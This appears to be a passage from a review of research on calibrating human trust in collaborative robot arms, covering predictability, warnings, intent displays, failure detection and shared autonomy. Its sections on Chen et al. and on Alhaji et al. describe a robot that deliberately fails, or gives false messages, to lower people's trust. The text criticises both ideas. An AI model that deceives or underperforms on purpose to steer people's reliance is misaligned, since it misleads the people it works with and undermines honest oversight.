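With the consistent robot, the worker undoes the four rusty screws by hand and leaves the other 16 to the robot. With the erratic one, they have to watch all 20. If watching takes half a minute per screw and undoing a screw by hand takes two minutes, the worker spends 8 minutes with the consistent robot. With the erratic robot, they spend 10 minutes watching and 8 undoing the four screws it fails on. Even if it failed on only one screw, they would spend 12 minutes, because they still wouldn't know which screw to watch. A worker who gets tired of this and watches only half the screws will miss two of the four failures on average.

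For trust to be calibrated, the worker should also trust the consistent robot completely with clean screws and not at all with rusty ones, but trust the erratic robot 80% with every screw. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A worker who trusts the consistent robot 80% with every screw has poor resolution and loses the benefit of its consistency.

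The worker benefits from this consistency only if the rust is visible. If it is on the thread, hidden inside the casing, the consistent robot looks as erratic as the other. It would help if the robot could detect the rust through its torque sensor and show a low chance of success before starting. Predictability can't replace reliability, however, because a robot that failed on all 20 screws would be predictable but useless.

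### What the reviews found

In 2011, Hancock and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined the results of many studies on what affects trust in robots. They grouped the factors into those concerning the robot, the person and the environment. According to the summary in *Trust-aware control in proximate human-robot teaming* (Washburn, Matsumoto and Riek, 2021), a robot's performance was a prominent predictor of trust, and reliability was the aspect of performance that predicted trust most consistently across studies. Washburn and colleagues also cite several studies in which people had more trust in machines that were more predictable.

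These results don't show how much predictability contributes to trust on its own. Making a robot fail at random, as with the erratic robot above, lowers both its reliability and its predictability. Separating the two effects would require comparing robots that fail equally often, some with a pattern that people can see and some without.

Later work gives people's expectations more weight. Washburn and colleagues cite a 2013 argument by Ososky and colleagues that calibrated trust depends more on how well a person understands what a robot can and can't do than on how well the robot performs. In their own earlier experiment, Washburn and colleagues told people beforehand what to expect from a robot that would make errors. People with low expectations regained more trust after an error than people with high expectations. The errors presumably surprised the low-expectation group less, which fits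 the idea that prediction matters. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that this group had less trust to regain.

The measurements are also a problem, because the first of Muir's four questions is about predictability, so a robot that becomes less predictable will score lower on trust almost by definition. Kohn (2021) warns that researchers often rely on a few popular questionnaires that may be flawed, and that newcomers tend to write their own without validating them. Before treating a correlation between predictability and trust as evidence, readers should check whether both scores include the same question.

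### Yielding and carrying on

Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues measured trust and predictability with separate questions in *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion*. They had 25 people assemble cardboard sandwiches while a robot arm reached over the same table to "season" the sandwiches from empty bottles. In some trials the arm stopped whenever it might hit the person, and in others it carried on. In some trials of each kind, the arm also made a short backward movement when a collision first became possible, much as people do when they reach for the same thing. Participants rated each combination from 1 to 5.

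| Arm's behaviour | Trust | Predictability | Robot's time for its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and backs off | 3.31 | 3.17 | 125 s |
| Stops | 3.31 | 3.25 | 120 s |
| Backs off, then carries on | 3.01 | 3.23 | 85 s |
| Carries on | 2.63 | 3.21 | 80 s |

People trusted the arm that stopped and backed off significantly more than the one that carried on. No other difference in trust was significant, and the predictability ratings hardly varied. The arm that stopped without backing off had the same average trust score as the one that did both, so backing off probably added little.

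The arm that carried on had the lowest trust score, even though it was the only one whose path and timing were the same for every participant. The other arms reacted to what people did. One participant preferred the robot to ignore them because it was easier to estimate what would happen next, but most people seem to have cared more about whether the arm would make way for them. This looks like a mild case of a machine that is predictable but harmful.

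The study was small and people met each behaviour only once, in sessions that averaged 20 minutes, so it could have missed a modest difference in predictability. But if predictability matters most early in a relationship, as the account from couples suggests, such short sessions should have been a good place to find its effect. People finished their sandwiches in about the same time whether or not the robot yielded, but the robot took about 50% longer when it did.

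### Breaking an expectation in the middle of a task

Hald (2021) tested the role of prediction more directly, by letting people get used to a robot and then changing its behaviour without warning. In a series of experiments for the thesis *Human-Robot Trust Assessment From Physical Apprehension Signals*, people repeated a short task with a robot and rated their trust after each round, with the change coming halfway through. One experiment used virtual reality and the rest used a real arm.

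| Task | Change halfway through | Significant drop in trust? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands over a wooden baton | From 25% to 50% of top speed | Yes |
| Same task | From 50% to 75%, or from 75% to 100% | No |
| Robot draws on paper that the person holds down | Faster | Yes |
| Same task | Slower | No |
| Virtual robot holds up a plate for the person to read | Faster | Yes |
| Same task | Slower | No |
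| Robot and person move cones across a table | Robot takes a different path, closer to the person | No |
| Same task | Robot moves a cone back to the wrong side | Yes |

All of these changes departed from what the robot had done before, but only some lowered trust. If trust were simply confidence about the robot's next move, slowing down should have damaged it as speeding up did. Hald suggests that feeling safe mattered more than predictability when the speed changed. With the cones, people trusted the robot less when it worked against the shared goal, but the study detected no loss of trust when it took an unexpected route to the right place. Both results fit Lee and See's definition better than one based on prediction alone.

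The evidence against a role for prediction is weaker than it may appear from the table. A non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop, and in the drawing task the result for slowing down was fairly close to significance (p = 0.09). The experiments also used different questionnaires. For the baton and drawing tasks, Hald averaged three ratings, one of which was how surprising the robot's motion was, so predictability was part of the score. In the virtual-reality version, participants reported only whether they felt safe. The drop after the robot sped up is therefore easy to believe, but it is a drop in felt safety and not necessarily in trust as a whole.

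Hald mainly wanted to detect a loss of trust from people's movements, expecting them to step or lean away from the robot. In the baton experiment, only the movement of the non-dominant hand was related to trust. Hald thinks the dominant hand may have kept reaching for the baton out of habit. The drawing and cone experiments, which tracked people from above, found no consistent link between trust and movement or distance. A person holding down a sheet of paper can't easily move away, whatever they feel. Neither can someone steadying a pump casing, so a robot that relied on seeing them move away would often miss a loss of trust.

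### Estimating trust from behaviour

Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) tried a wider set of signals in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*. Fourteen people held a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. After each round the robot changed its speed, its distance from the person or the height from which it poured, and the person said whether they trusted the new motion or their previous favourite more. This gave 210 comparisons.

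The researchers then trained a program that predicted these choices correctly 84% of the time from how the person and the robot had moved. The most useful signals were how soon people started moving after the robot did and how much they looked at the task. People who moved their heads more tended to prefer the new motion, while those who froze tended to reject it. This is nearly the opposite of what Hald expected, and it may help explain why looking for people who drew back didn't work.

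Campagna and colleagues also included a score for the robot's predictability, which they calculated from jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so that smoother motion scored higher. Contrary to their expectations, smoother motion didn't consistently go with more trust, and neither did a straighter path, which they used as a measure of legibility. They suggest that people may have preferred quick, direct movements. Smoothness may also be a poor measure of predictability, since an arm can move smoothly to the wrong part or jerk the same way every time.

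The 84% probably overstates how well the program would work on a new person. The researchers added 630 artificial comparisons to the 210 real ones and labelled each to match the real comparisons closest to it. The reported accuracy appears to include these artificial cases, which should be easy for such a program to predict. The signals also varied between people. One participant tended to prefer the new motion when they looked at the task more, and another when they looked at it less. Since people were choosing between two motions, the program can predict which one they trust more, but not whether they trust either too much.

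### Trust that rises without better results

*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) is a pilot study of whether people trust a robot more when it is more responsive. In the study, 29 people solved puzzles with a small talking robot that ran without a hidden human operator. One version answered questions and checked in, but did little else. The other offered help and encouragement when it detected hesitation or frustration. Among people whose conversations with the robot worked, those with the responsive version averaged 67 out of 100 on one trust scale, compared with 39 for the others. On a second scale, the averages were 77 and 59. The two groups' puzzle scores, 66% and 60%, did not differ significantly.

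Some of the extra trust in the friendly robot may have been justified, because it gave useful guidance in more of its turns (84% compared with 68%) and unhelpful answers in fewer, even if this better guidance didn't show in the scores. Heron and Lau left out five sessions in which speech recognition failed most of the time. When they put these back, the estimated effect on trust fell by about half on both scales, and they could no longer rule out that it was zero. Nobody touched the robot in this study, so it provides little evidence about contact work. It does suggest that a robot's manner can raise trust a good deal while results stay about the same.

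### Why more trust isn't the aim

The idea that trust should match a machine's performance goes back to Muir in 1987, as Kraus (2019) notes in *The More You Know*, a study of automated driving. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the machine too little to begin with. Malle and colleagues describe an experiment in which too little trust was clearly not the problem. People were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that appeared to be delivering food, although nothing about its appearance showed that it had any business inside.

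Losing trust in a robot may not stop people from following its instructions. Hald cites a study by Salem and colleagues in which people rated a home robot that made mistakes as less trustworthy than one that worked properly, but were not significantly less willing to follow its instructions. Designers therefore can't assume that people will stop relying on a robot once they have seen it fail.

Chen and colleagues use a scored task to quantify the harm of trusting a robot too much. The robot clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, and a person can let it try or move the object themselves. The team gains 3 points if the robot moves the glass safely, loses 9 if the robot breaks it, and scores zero if the person steps in. If the robot never fails, the team misses out on 3 points whenever the person moves the glass. If the robot drops the glass 90% of the time, letting it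 try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the person should always step in.

The researchers first tested a robot that never failed, with 201 people online and 20 in the laboratory. People stepped in less as their trust grew. A robot that took this into account moved the low-risk bottles first and left the glass until last. In the laboratory, people stepped in to save the glass 71% less often with this robot than with one that started with the glass. Raising trust helped here because people had started with too little of it.

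Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that usually dropped the glass, and compared a strategy that maximised trust with one that maximised the team's score. Over 10,000 runs, the trust-maximising strategy averaged −1.65 points and the score-maximising one −1.36. The score-maximising robot began with the can to see whether the person would step in. If they didn't, it inferred that their trust was too high and deliberately failed to pick up the bottles, so that they would be more likely to step in to save the glass.

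This shows that more trust can make a team do worse, but faking failures is a strange way to calibrate trust. Calibrated trust in this robot would be high for bottles and low for the glass. The robot handles bottles well, but because it drops them on purpose, the person ends up trusting it too little with them. The strategy works in the simulation because the model represents trust as a single number for all objects, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They chose deliberate failure partly because their arm couldn't speak. A robot with a screen or a voice could warn the person that it will probably drop the glass.

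## Displays, warnings and explanations

A robot with a voice or a screen can tell people directly what it expects. The arm at the repair bench might announce its intent by saying that it is about to fetch the left-hand part. It might express its confidence, or how likely it thinks it is to succeed, by warning that it will probably ruin the next screw. It might also explain something it did, such as backing off a screw because the thread was about to strip.

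Israelsen (2017), in the survey *I can assure you … that it's going to be all right*, calls all of these "assurances", meaning any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. The category is convenient for studying trust, but workers use the messages for different decisions. Intent helps them decide where to put their hands, and confidence helps them decide whether to do the job themselves. An explanation mostly helps with the next job. The arm can also give one message correctly and omit another. For example, it may announce that it will undo the rusted screw without warning that it will shear off the head.

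### Showing what the robot will do

Designers have tried several ways of displaying intent. Most have an obvious weakness when the person has both hands in the work.

| Medium | What it can show | Weakness at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on the robot | That the arm is about to move | The worker has to learn what the light means, and it can't show a path |
| Projection onto the bench | The target, or a path across a surface | It needs a flat surface and can't show height, and the arm may block the beam |
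| Screen | Text, a picture or a predicted video | The worker has to look away from the job |
| Headset | The planned path in three dimensions, where it will happen | Anyone near the arm without a headset sees nothing |

Headsets seem to be the best display for robot arms, which move up and down as well as across. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether an arm's planned motion would hit blocks on a table. With a headset that drew the motion over the real scene, people were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time than with the next best method. The other methods were a flat display and no display. The participants had no other task, though, so a worker who is also steadying a pump might benefit less.

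Lights are cheaper than displays that people have to wear. LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces*, compared three light signals with three motion signals on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Each signal showed which arm was about to move. For the light signals, the eyes on Baxter's screen glanced to one side, a light came on partway along the arm, or an LED bracelet lit up near the gripper. For the motion signals, the robot turned its head, twitched its elbow, or opened and closed its gripper. In a seventh condition it only paused. The researchers analysed data from 84 people, 12 in each condition, who sorted coloured blocks on a table while the robot sorted its own.

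Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 whether they had noticed the robot signalling. The average was 5.00 for lights, 4.89 for motion and 2.92 for the pause. Lights and motion both scored higher than the pause but didn't differ significantly from each other. Among the light and motion signals, the bracelet scored highest, at 5.83, and the gripper signal lowest, at 4.00. When people had to circle the part of the robot that had signalled, 86% of the answers for the bracelet were correct, compared with 22% for the elbow twitch, which many people mistook for a movement of the gripper.

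The gripper signal also got the highest average for understanding what the robot was doing (6.00), but the differences in understanding weren't significant. LeMasurier and colleagues think people saw the opening and closing as part of picking up blocks. If so, they understood the robot's behaviour without noticing that it was signalling. Any signal that uses motions the job also needs has this problem, which is a good reason to prefer a light.

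The signals may not have helped with the job. People's reports of how well they noticed the signals and understood the robot explained almost none of the variation in how long they took. This may be because each signal only distinguished left from right, and people already knew the rules, which seventeen of them said they had used to work out where the robot would go. The signals would probably help more if the robot chose its own targets.

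The written comments showed that 19 people believed the robot sensed them and worked around them, when in fact it followed fixed positions. Thirteen of them also wrote that they had to work around the robot. A light that shows which arm will move next doesn't correct the belief that the robot senses people. Someone with their fingers beside a screw may need a separate signal that turns on only when the arm has detected their hand.

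An intent display also has to reflect what controls the robot's movements, which is a particular problem when the display shows pictures generated by a learned policy. When a person and a robot share control, the display may need to show the help the robot plans to give.

### What European law will require

Manufacturers will soon have a legal reason to work on this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires a machine, where relevant, to give its operators clear notice of the actions it plans and the reasons for them. This clause, which is among the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, covers intent and explanation but doesn't mention the chance of success.

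The clause applies to machines with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy. An arm that repeats a fixed program presumably falls outside it. It is less clear whether the clause covers a neural network that learned its behaviour in the factory and no longer changes. The clause appears under ergonomics, among measures to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the regulation requires the manufacturer to get as close as possible.

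The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Machines placed on the market under the old rules before that date can still be sold, so the clause won't apply to many robot arms already in use. An amendment to EU law on artificial intelligence that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not change the date, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. The amendment requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

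The new rules on matters such as human oversight and risk management will apply only to high-risk machines. According to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), a machine counts as high-risk only if it belongs to a category that requires outside assessment and its AI either has a safety function or could endanger people by failing. The department expects few current machines to qualify. For most robot arms, the existing clause on planned actions will probably matter more.

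### Saying "I can" or "I cannot"

Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, tested spoken messages about confidence on a job much like the one at the repair bench. Thirty-two people wore a headset that added a virtual robot arm and virtual car batteries to the real room. They moved the batteries to the arm one at a time and told it which screw to loosen. Each of the five batteries had four screws, and the number of rusty ones increased from none on the first battery to all four on the last. The researchers told people that the arm could definitely handle normal screws but might fail with rusty ones, and that a battery could explode if the arm hit it.

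In the first half of the experiment, the arm didn't say whether it would succeed. Everyone did one run with a reliable arm, which loosened every screw, and one with a failing arm, which loosened only the normal ones. With rusty screws, the failing arm got stuck or didn't bring the screw to the bin, and on the last battery it missed the screws and caused an explosion. Half the people started with the reliable arm. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each battery.

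Average trust in the reliable arm rose from 5.22 to 6.00, while trust in the failing arm fell from 5.88 to 2.69. Alhaji and colleagues estimate that trust fell about twice as fast as it rose, even when they exclude the explosion. Their averages suggest a bigger gap, since over the first four batteries trust fell by 1.5 points for the failing arm and rose by 0.6 for the reliable one. However, trust that starts above 5 on a 7-point scale has little room to rise. The ratings were also noisy, since the two arms' averages differed by 0.66 on the first battery even though both arms behaved identically.

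The researchers also asked about predictability and other possible factors in trust, and counted a factor as relevant if its correlation with trust was at least 0.6. For the reliable arm, predictability met this threshold after every battery, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.71, as did faith that the arm would cope with future situations and the sense that people could count on it. For the failing arm, predictability met the threshold only after the second battery, and no factor met it after every battery.

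Alhaji and colleagues suggest that trust may depend on different things when it grows and when it shrinks. This is possible, but a cut-off of 0.6 may exaggerate the difference, because it excludes even a factor at 0.59. The failing arm failed in several ways, so people may have had little basis for judging how predictable it was. The results also conflict with the idea that predictability comes first and faith last, because both were already related to trust after the first battery.

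### Correct and false messages

In the second half, 16 people worked only with the reliable arm and the other 16 only with the failing one. Before each rusty screw, the arm said "I can" or "I cannot". These statements were always right in one run and always wrong in the other, and people rated their trust after each run. The researchers compared these ratings with the last rating from the silent run.

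| Arm | Silent | Correct messages | False messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 5.81 | 5.62 ("I can") | 4.50 ("I cannot") |
| Failing | 3.25 | 4.88 ("I cannot") | 4.19 ("I can") |

Correct warnings significantly raised trust in the failing robot arm, but correct assurances did not significantly change trust in the reliable one. False warnings lowered trust in the reliable arm. Alhaji and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to give feedback only when it expects to fail.

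Correct warnings probably raised trust in the failing arm by less than the 1.63 points measured against silence. Trust was also 0.94 points higher with false assurances than with silence, though this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.07). The silent runs always came first, so both increases may have come partly from people getting used to an arm that fails. The comparison between correct and false messages avoids this problem because the researchers varied their order, and trust was only 0.69 points higher with correct messages.

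It also isn't clear whether the extra trust was in the robot's ability or in its warnings, because a single question about overall trust can't separate the two. An arm that ruins every rusty screw but always gives a warning deserves no more trust with rusty screws than one that ruins them without warning. But its warnings deserve to be believed, and a worker can safely leave it the clean screws.

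People also couldn't act on the warning. The arm waited for them to say "go", and they had to say it, though some hesitated after hearing "I cannot". At a real bench, the warning would let the worker step in with a screwdriver. The experiment therefore measures what people think of a robot that says it will fail, but doesn't show whether the warning would help them rely on it more sensibly.

### Should a robot lie to lower trust?

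Alhaji and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that deliberately false feedback could lower trust when it gets too high. False feedback lowered trust only in the reliable arm, where the trust was warranted. People who trust a robot too much are working with one that is worse than they think, like the failing arm. False feedback from that arm meant saying "I can" before a failure, and people trusted the arm more after those messages than after silence.

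When people trust a robot too much, it can make them more careful by warning them truthfully about what it can't do. For example, a robot arm can say "I cannot" when it faces a rusty screw it can't remove.

False warnings also make true ones less useful. Suppose the arm will ruin 10 of 100 screws and warns about exactly those. Every warning is worth acting on. If it adds 40 false warnings to keep the worker on guard, only one warning in five is true. The worker either does 40 screws by hand unnecessarily or starts to ignore the warnings, including the true ones.

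### When a warning pays

Alhaji and colleagues note that their findings differ from those of Desai and colleagues, who studied people controlling a robot remotely. The robot showed how confident it was in its sensor data, which improved people's choices about when to take control but didn't change how much they trusted it.

This may be the better outcome, because good feedback about confidence tells people when to rely on a robot, and they can follow it without changing their general opinion of the machine. The results may also differ because Desai and colleagues' participants could take control when confidence was low, while those in the battery study had to watch the failure happen.

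How useful a warning is depends on what a failure costs. Suppose it takes the worker 1 minute to undo a screw by hand and 10 minutes to drill out one that the arm has ruined, and a success by the arm costs the worker no time. If the chance of failure is p, leaving the screw to the arm costs 10p minutes on average. The worker should step in when

10p > 1, or p > 10%

More generally, the worker should take over when the robot's chance of failure is greater than the cost of doing the job by hand divided by the cost of a failure. Here, the worker should take over even when the robot is 85% likely to succeed.

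The stated confidence must be accurate for each screw, not just on average. Suppose the arm ruins 1% of the 80 clean screws in a batch of 100 and 60% of the 20 rusty ones. If it showed 87% confidence of success for every screw, that figure would be about right on average, but too low for the clean screws and far too high for the rusty ones.

| What the arm reports | What the worker does | Expected time lost |
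|---|---|---|
| The true chance of failure for each screw | Undoes the 20 rusty screws by hand | 28 minutes |
| The average, 12.8%, for every screw | Undoes all 100 by hand | 100 minutes |
| 1% for every screw | Leaves all 100 to the arm | 128 minutes |

The arm that reports the average is perfectly calibrated over the whole batch, but it is of little use because it gives the same message for every screw. The overconfident arm is worse than having no arm.

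When the possible harm is an injury, a robot's stated confidence is much harder to use. If a failure is 500 times as bad as a minute of manual work, the worker should step in whenever the chance of failure is above 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that an arm fails less often than that, someone would have to watch about 1,500 attempts without a failure. In such cases, it makes more sense to limit the arm's force or keep hands out of its way than to display a percentage.

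### Predicting the failures of learned policies

A vision-language-action model has no variable for its chance of success, so engineers have to add a way to estimate it. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) build a failure detector using only recordings of successful runs. It reduces the policy's observations and actions to a score that rises when the situation looks unfamiliar, and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses further successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms.

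In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) train a small detector on the internal activity of vision-language-action models during successful and failed runs. The detector outputs a single score for the likelihood of failure. They found that signs of coming failure in this activity are similar across tasks, so the detector can also work on tasks it wasn't trained on. The detector resembles the probes that researchers use to recover a policy's predictions.

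Limiting false alarms doesn't guarantee that the system catches failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, the alarm goes off in 5% of the successful ones, and it catches 4 of the 5 failures. The worker hears about nine alarms, and about 46% of them come before a real failure. With the costs above, the worker should still act on every alarm, because 46% is far above the 10% chance of failure that justifies acting. They can relax when there is no alarm, since the chance of failure is then only about 1%. But a worker who doesn't do this calculation may remember only that most alarms are false.

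Both methods monitor the robot while it works, whereas the arm in the battery study spoke before it started. A late alarm may still stop the arm from dropping a part, but it won't help if the screw head has already sheared off. The methods' scores also can't be read as probabilities until someone has compared them with the outcomes of many runs.

### How people read a success rate

Even an accurate percentage is useful only if people interpret it well. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave people without robotics training real results from three published robot-learning systems. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each person judged 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. Before each video, they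 saw some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed at that task.

People were more comfortable with the robot when the success rates were higher, as the researchers had expected. Each of the four facts also made people feel better informed. But only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions of whether the robot would succeed, and even then they were right only 61.9% of the time.

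This is a poor result. The tasks succeeded about 66% of the time on average, and the researchers chose the videos to match the real rates, so someone who always predicted success would have been right about as often. The measure may partly explain the result, because nobody made an explicit prediction. The researchers counted people as predicting success if they agreed that they were confident in the robot, and counted everyone else, including people who were neutral, as predicting failure.

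When people were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues take this as a possible sign of miscalibration. Such confidence would certainly be miscalibrated at the bench, where a 24% chance of failure is more than twice the level at which the worker should step in. One participant said that anything below 70% "felt iffy". That threshold is reasonable when failure means a dropped banana, but too low when it means a ruined pump. A display could help by showing the threshold for the job next to the estimate.

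Descriptions of failures didn't make people more comfortable or better at predicting success, but 63% said the robot's estimate of how it might fail was useful, and 71% said the same about past failures on a similar task. This makes sense, because someone who knows that an arm tends to drop things can put a hand underneath, even if they can't tell when it will drop one. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf. Some wanted to know whether a failure could damage something or hurt someone, which a success rate doesn't show.

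The "estimates" in the online study were measured results labelled as estimates. A real robot's estimates would be less accurate, so people would probably predict its success less well. Participants were also split on whether to believe estimates, with 31 written responses favouring real data and 30 favouring estimates. Several people said that the value of data from a similar task depended on how similar the task was. The arm at the bench might therefore show both, for example "60% likely to work; 7 of the last 10 screws like this came out whole".

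### Motion that shows a limit

A robot can also use its body to show that it can't do something. If the arm can't lift a casing, its motors may stall, and the worker can't see why it has stopped. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, design motions that show both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't. Their planner looks for the motion that most resembles a successful attempt while staying within the robot's physical limits. With a heavy casing, the arm might keep its grip and carry out as much of the lifting motion as it can. In their user study, people who saw such motions better understood the robot's goal and why it couldn't achieve it, and were more willing to work with it again.

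Legible motion, which shows a person the robot's goal, can also show a limit on what the robot can do. This works best for failures that people can recognise from movement, such as not being strong enough or not reaching far enough. It is hard to see how an arm could act out a 60% chance of ruining a screw thread. The robot also needs information about its limit beforehand, and an arm that strains at a casing near someone's fingers should do so slowly and with little force.

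### Explaining what happened

The most convincing explanation may not be the most informative. In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps by recording how people did it. The robot used a model of the order of steps, such as pushing before twisting, and a model of the forces its hand should sense. When the researchers showed people different explanations of the robot's behaviour, a detailed display of its decisions as it made them produced more trust than a written summary.

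The display and the summary differed in timing as well as form, so the comparison doesn't show that pictures are better than words. A short spoken comment at the right moment could perhaps help a worker as much. Edmonds and colleagues also found that the explanations that produced the most trust didn't necessarily correspond to the parts of the system that contributed most to performance. A designer who chooses explanations by how much trust they produce could therefore show people the parts of the robot's reasoning that matter less to its performance.

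Another approach is to ask what the person is missing. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that a plan looks wrong because the person's picture of the robot and its surroundings differs from the robot's own. The robot doesn't have to describe its whole model. It looks for the smallest set of corrections, E, that would make its plan the best one in the person's picture:

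C(plan, H + E) = C*(H + E)

Here H is the person's picture, and H + E is that picture after the corrections. In the corrected picture, C is the cost of the robot's plan and C* is the lowest cost of any plan.

Suppose the worker expects the arm to reach across the bench in 4 seconds, but it goes around the edge in 9. The worker doesn't know that a loose cable hangs over the direct route, and that the arm would take 12 seconds that way because it would have to creep past the cable. They also don't know that the arm has a new camera and a different gripper. The robot only needs to mention the cable, because the worker would then also expect the route around the edge to be the quickest.

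A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If the worker later finds out that the arm can lift parts over the cable in 7 seconds, the route around the edge looks wrong again, unless the worker also knows that this part was too heavy to lift that high. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that remains valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Here it would mention both the cable and the part's weight.

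The robot could instead choose a plan that needs no explanation, as the block-stacking arm did. If that plan takes 2 extra seconds per tower and a sentence about which blocks are heavy takes 10 seconds, explaining is quicker overall from the sixth tower on. But model reconciliation requires the robot to have a fair idea of what the person believes and a planner that can compare plans by measures such as time. A policy that maps camera images straight to motor commands has no explicit model to compare with the person's.

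### Teaching people how a robot decides

An explanation covers one event, but a person who works with a robot every day would do better to learn the policy behind its decisions. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, treats this learning as working out how much weight the robot gives to different factors. Each demonstration rules out some possible weights.

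A worker can learn how a robot arm weighs speed against distance from their hand by watching which routes it takes. Suppose the arm gives each route 1 penalty point per second, plus w points for each centimetre it passes closer than 20 cm to the hand. The worker knows this rule but not the value of w. If the arm takes a 3-second route that stays 20 cm away over a 2-second one that passes at 5 cm, the worker can infer that 3 < 2 + 15w, so w is more than 0.067. If it takes a 2-second route that passes at 12 cm over the same 3-second one, then 2 + 8w < 3, so w is less than 0.125. After these two demonstrations, the worker has a good idea of when the arm will come close. Few people would do the algebra, but they may reason along these lines.

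Narayan tested whether mistakes make good teaching material, as they seem to in mathematics classes. Thirty-nine people learned the policies of two simulated robots that moved around a grid. One of the robots delivered packages and avoided mud. Participants watched demonstrations and then took practice tests. One group predicted the robot's path, and another also explained their predictions. The third group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and corrected it. Narayan based the wrong paths on mistakes people had made in an earlier study, such as thinking the robot would cut through mud to save a couple of moves. At the bench, the equivalent would be to show the worker a video of the arm squeezing past their hand and ask why the arm would never do that.

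The results didn't support any of the study's six hypotheses. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted the robot's path, either straight after the lesson or a day or so later, when 30 people returned. On average, the two groups that wrote explanations gave more correct answers in the later test than in the first, while the group that only made predictions gave fewer. The thesis presents this as a sign of better retention, but with 8 to 12 people left in each group and a p-value of 0.59, the difference could easily be due to chance.

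The written explanations may be more useful than the comparison. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about the robot's costs and rewards, and they generally predicted its path better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. This suggests that it would help to tell workers what trade-offs an arm is making, which they also need to know if they want to correct them. It doesn't show that teaching people to reason this way would improve their predictions, because the people who did so may already have been better at predicting.

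## Shared autonomy when person and robot expect different things

A worker may understand how a robot arm makes its decisions and still want something other than what the robot expects. This matters most when the worker and the robot control the arm at the same time. In shared autonomy, a robot combines a person's input with its own decisions to reach a common goal. At the repair bench, the worker might steer the arm with a joystick while the robot adds its own motion towards the part it expects them to want.

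### Between manual control and full autonomy

| Kind of control | What the worker does | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers every movement | Copies the joystick |
| Shared autonomy | Steers roughly towards a part | Infers which part it is and helps to steer |
| Supervisory control | Asks for the left part | Plans and carries out the whole reach |
| Full autonomy | Nothing | Chooses a part and fetches it |

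The terms come largely from space robotics, as Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) explain in the review *Shared Control/Autonomy*. Ferrell and Sheridan had proposed supervisory control for cases where direct control wouldn't work, such as when signals took too long to reach the robot. In the early 1970s, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used "shared control" for systems that inferred the task from an operator's inputs and adjusted the robot's actions to suit. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, in work such as ROTEX, a German experiment in which a robot in space used its own sensors to make fine adjustments.

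In *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021) reserve "shared autonomy" for robots that adjust their own share of the control, and "shared control" for robots whose share a person sets. Hagenow and colleagues use the terms interchangeably, as early researchers did.

*A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) divides shared control into three parts. The robot has to detect what the person wants, a rule has to divide control between them, and the robot has to give the person information. When a person and a robot carry a table, for example, force sensors detect where the person wants to go, a rule divides the effort, and the person feels the robot's share through the table. With a robotic hand, electrodes read the wearer's muscle activity to select a grip, the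 hand regulates its own grip force to prevent slipping, and a device on the arm can let the wearer feel the contact.

### Inferring the goal from the person's input

Many of these robots use Bayes' rule to update their belief over goals after every input:

b_{t+1}(g) ∝ P(u_t | x_t, g) · b_t(g)

Here b_t(g) is the probability of goal g at time t, x_t is the arm's position and u_t is the person's input. The sign ∝ means that the robot rescales the results to add up to 1. To use the formula, the robot needs a model of how someone who wants g would steer. The model in *Legible Shared Autonomy* is a common one, in which an input's probability increases exponentially with the progress it makes towards g, minus a penalty for effort:

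P(u | x, g) ∝ exp(β · (progress towards g − effort))

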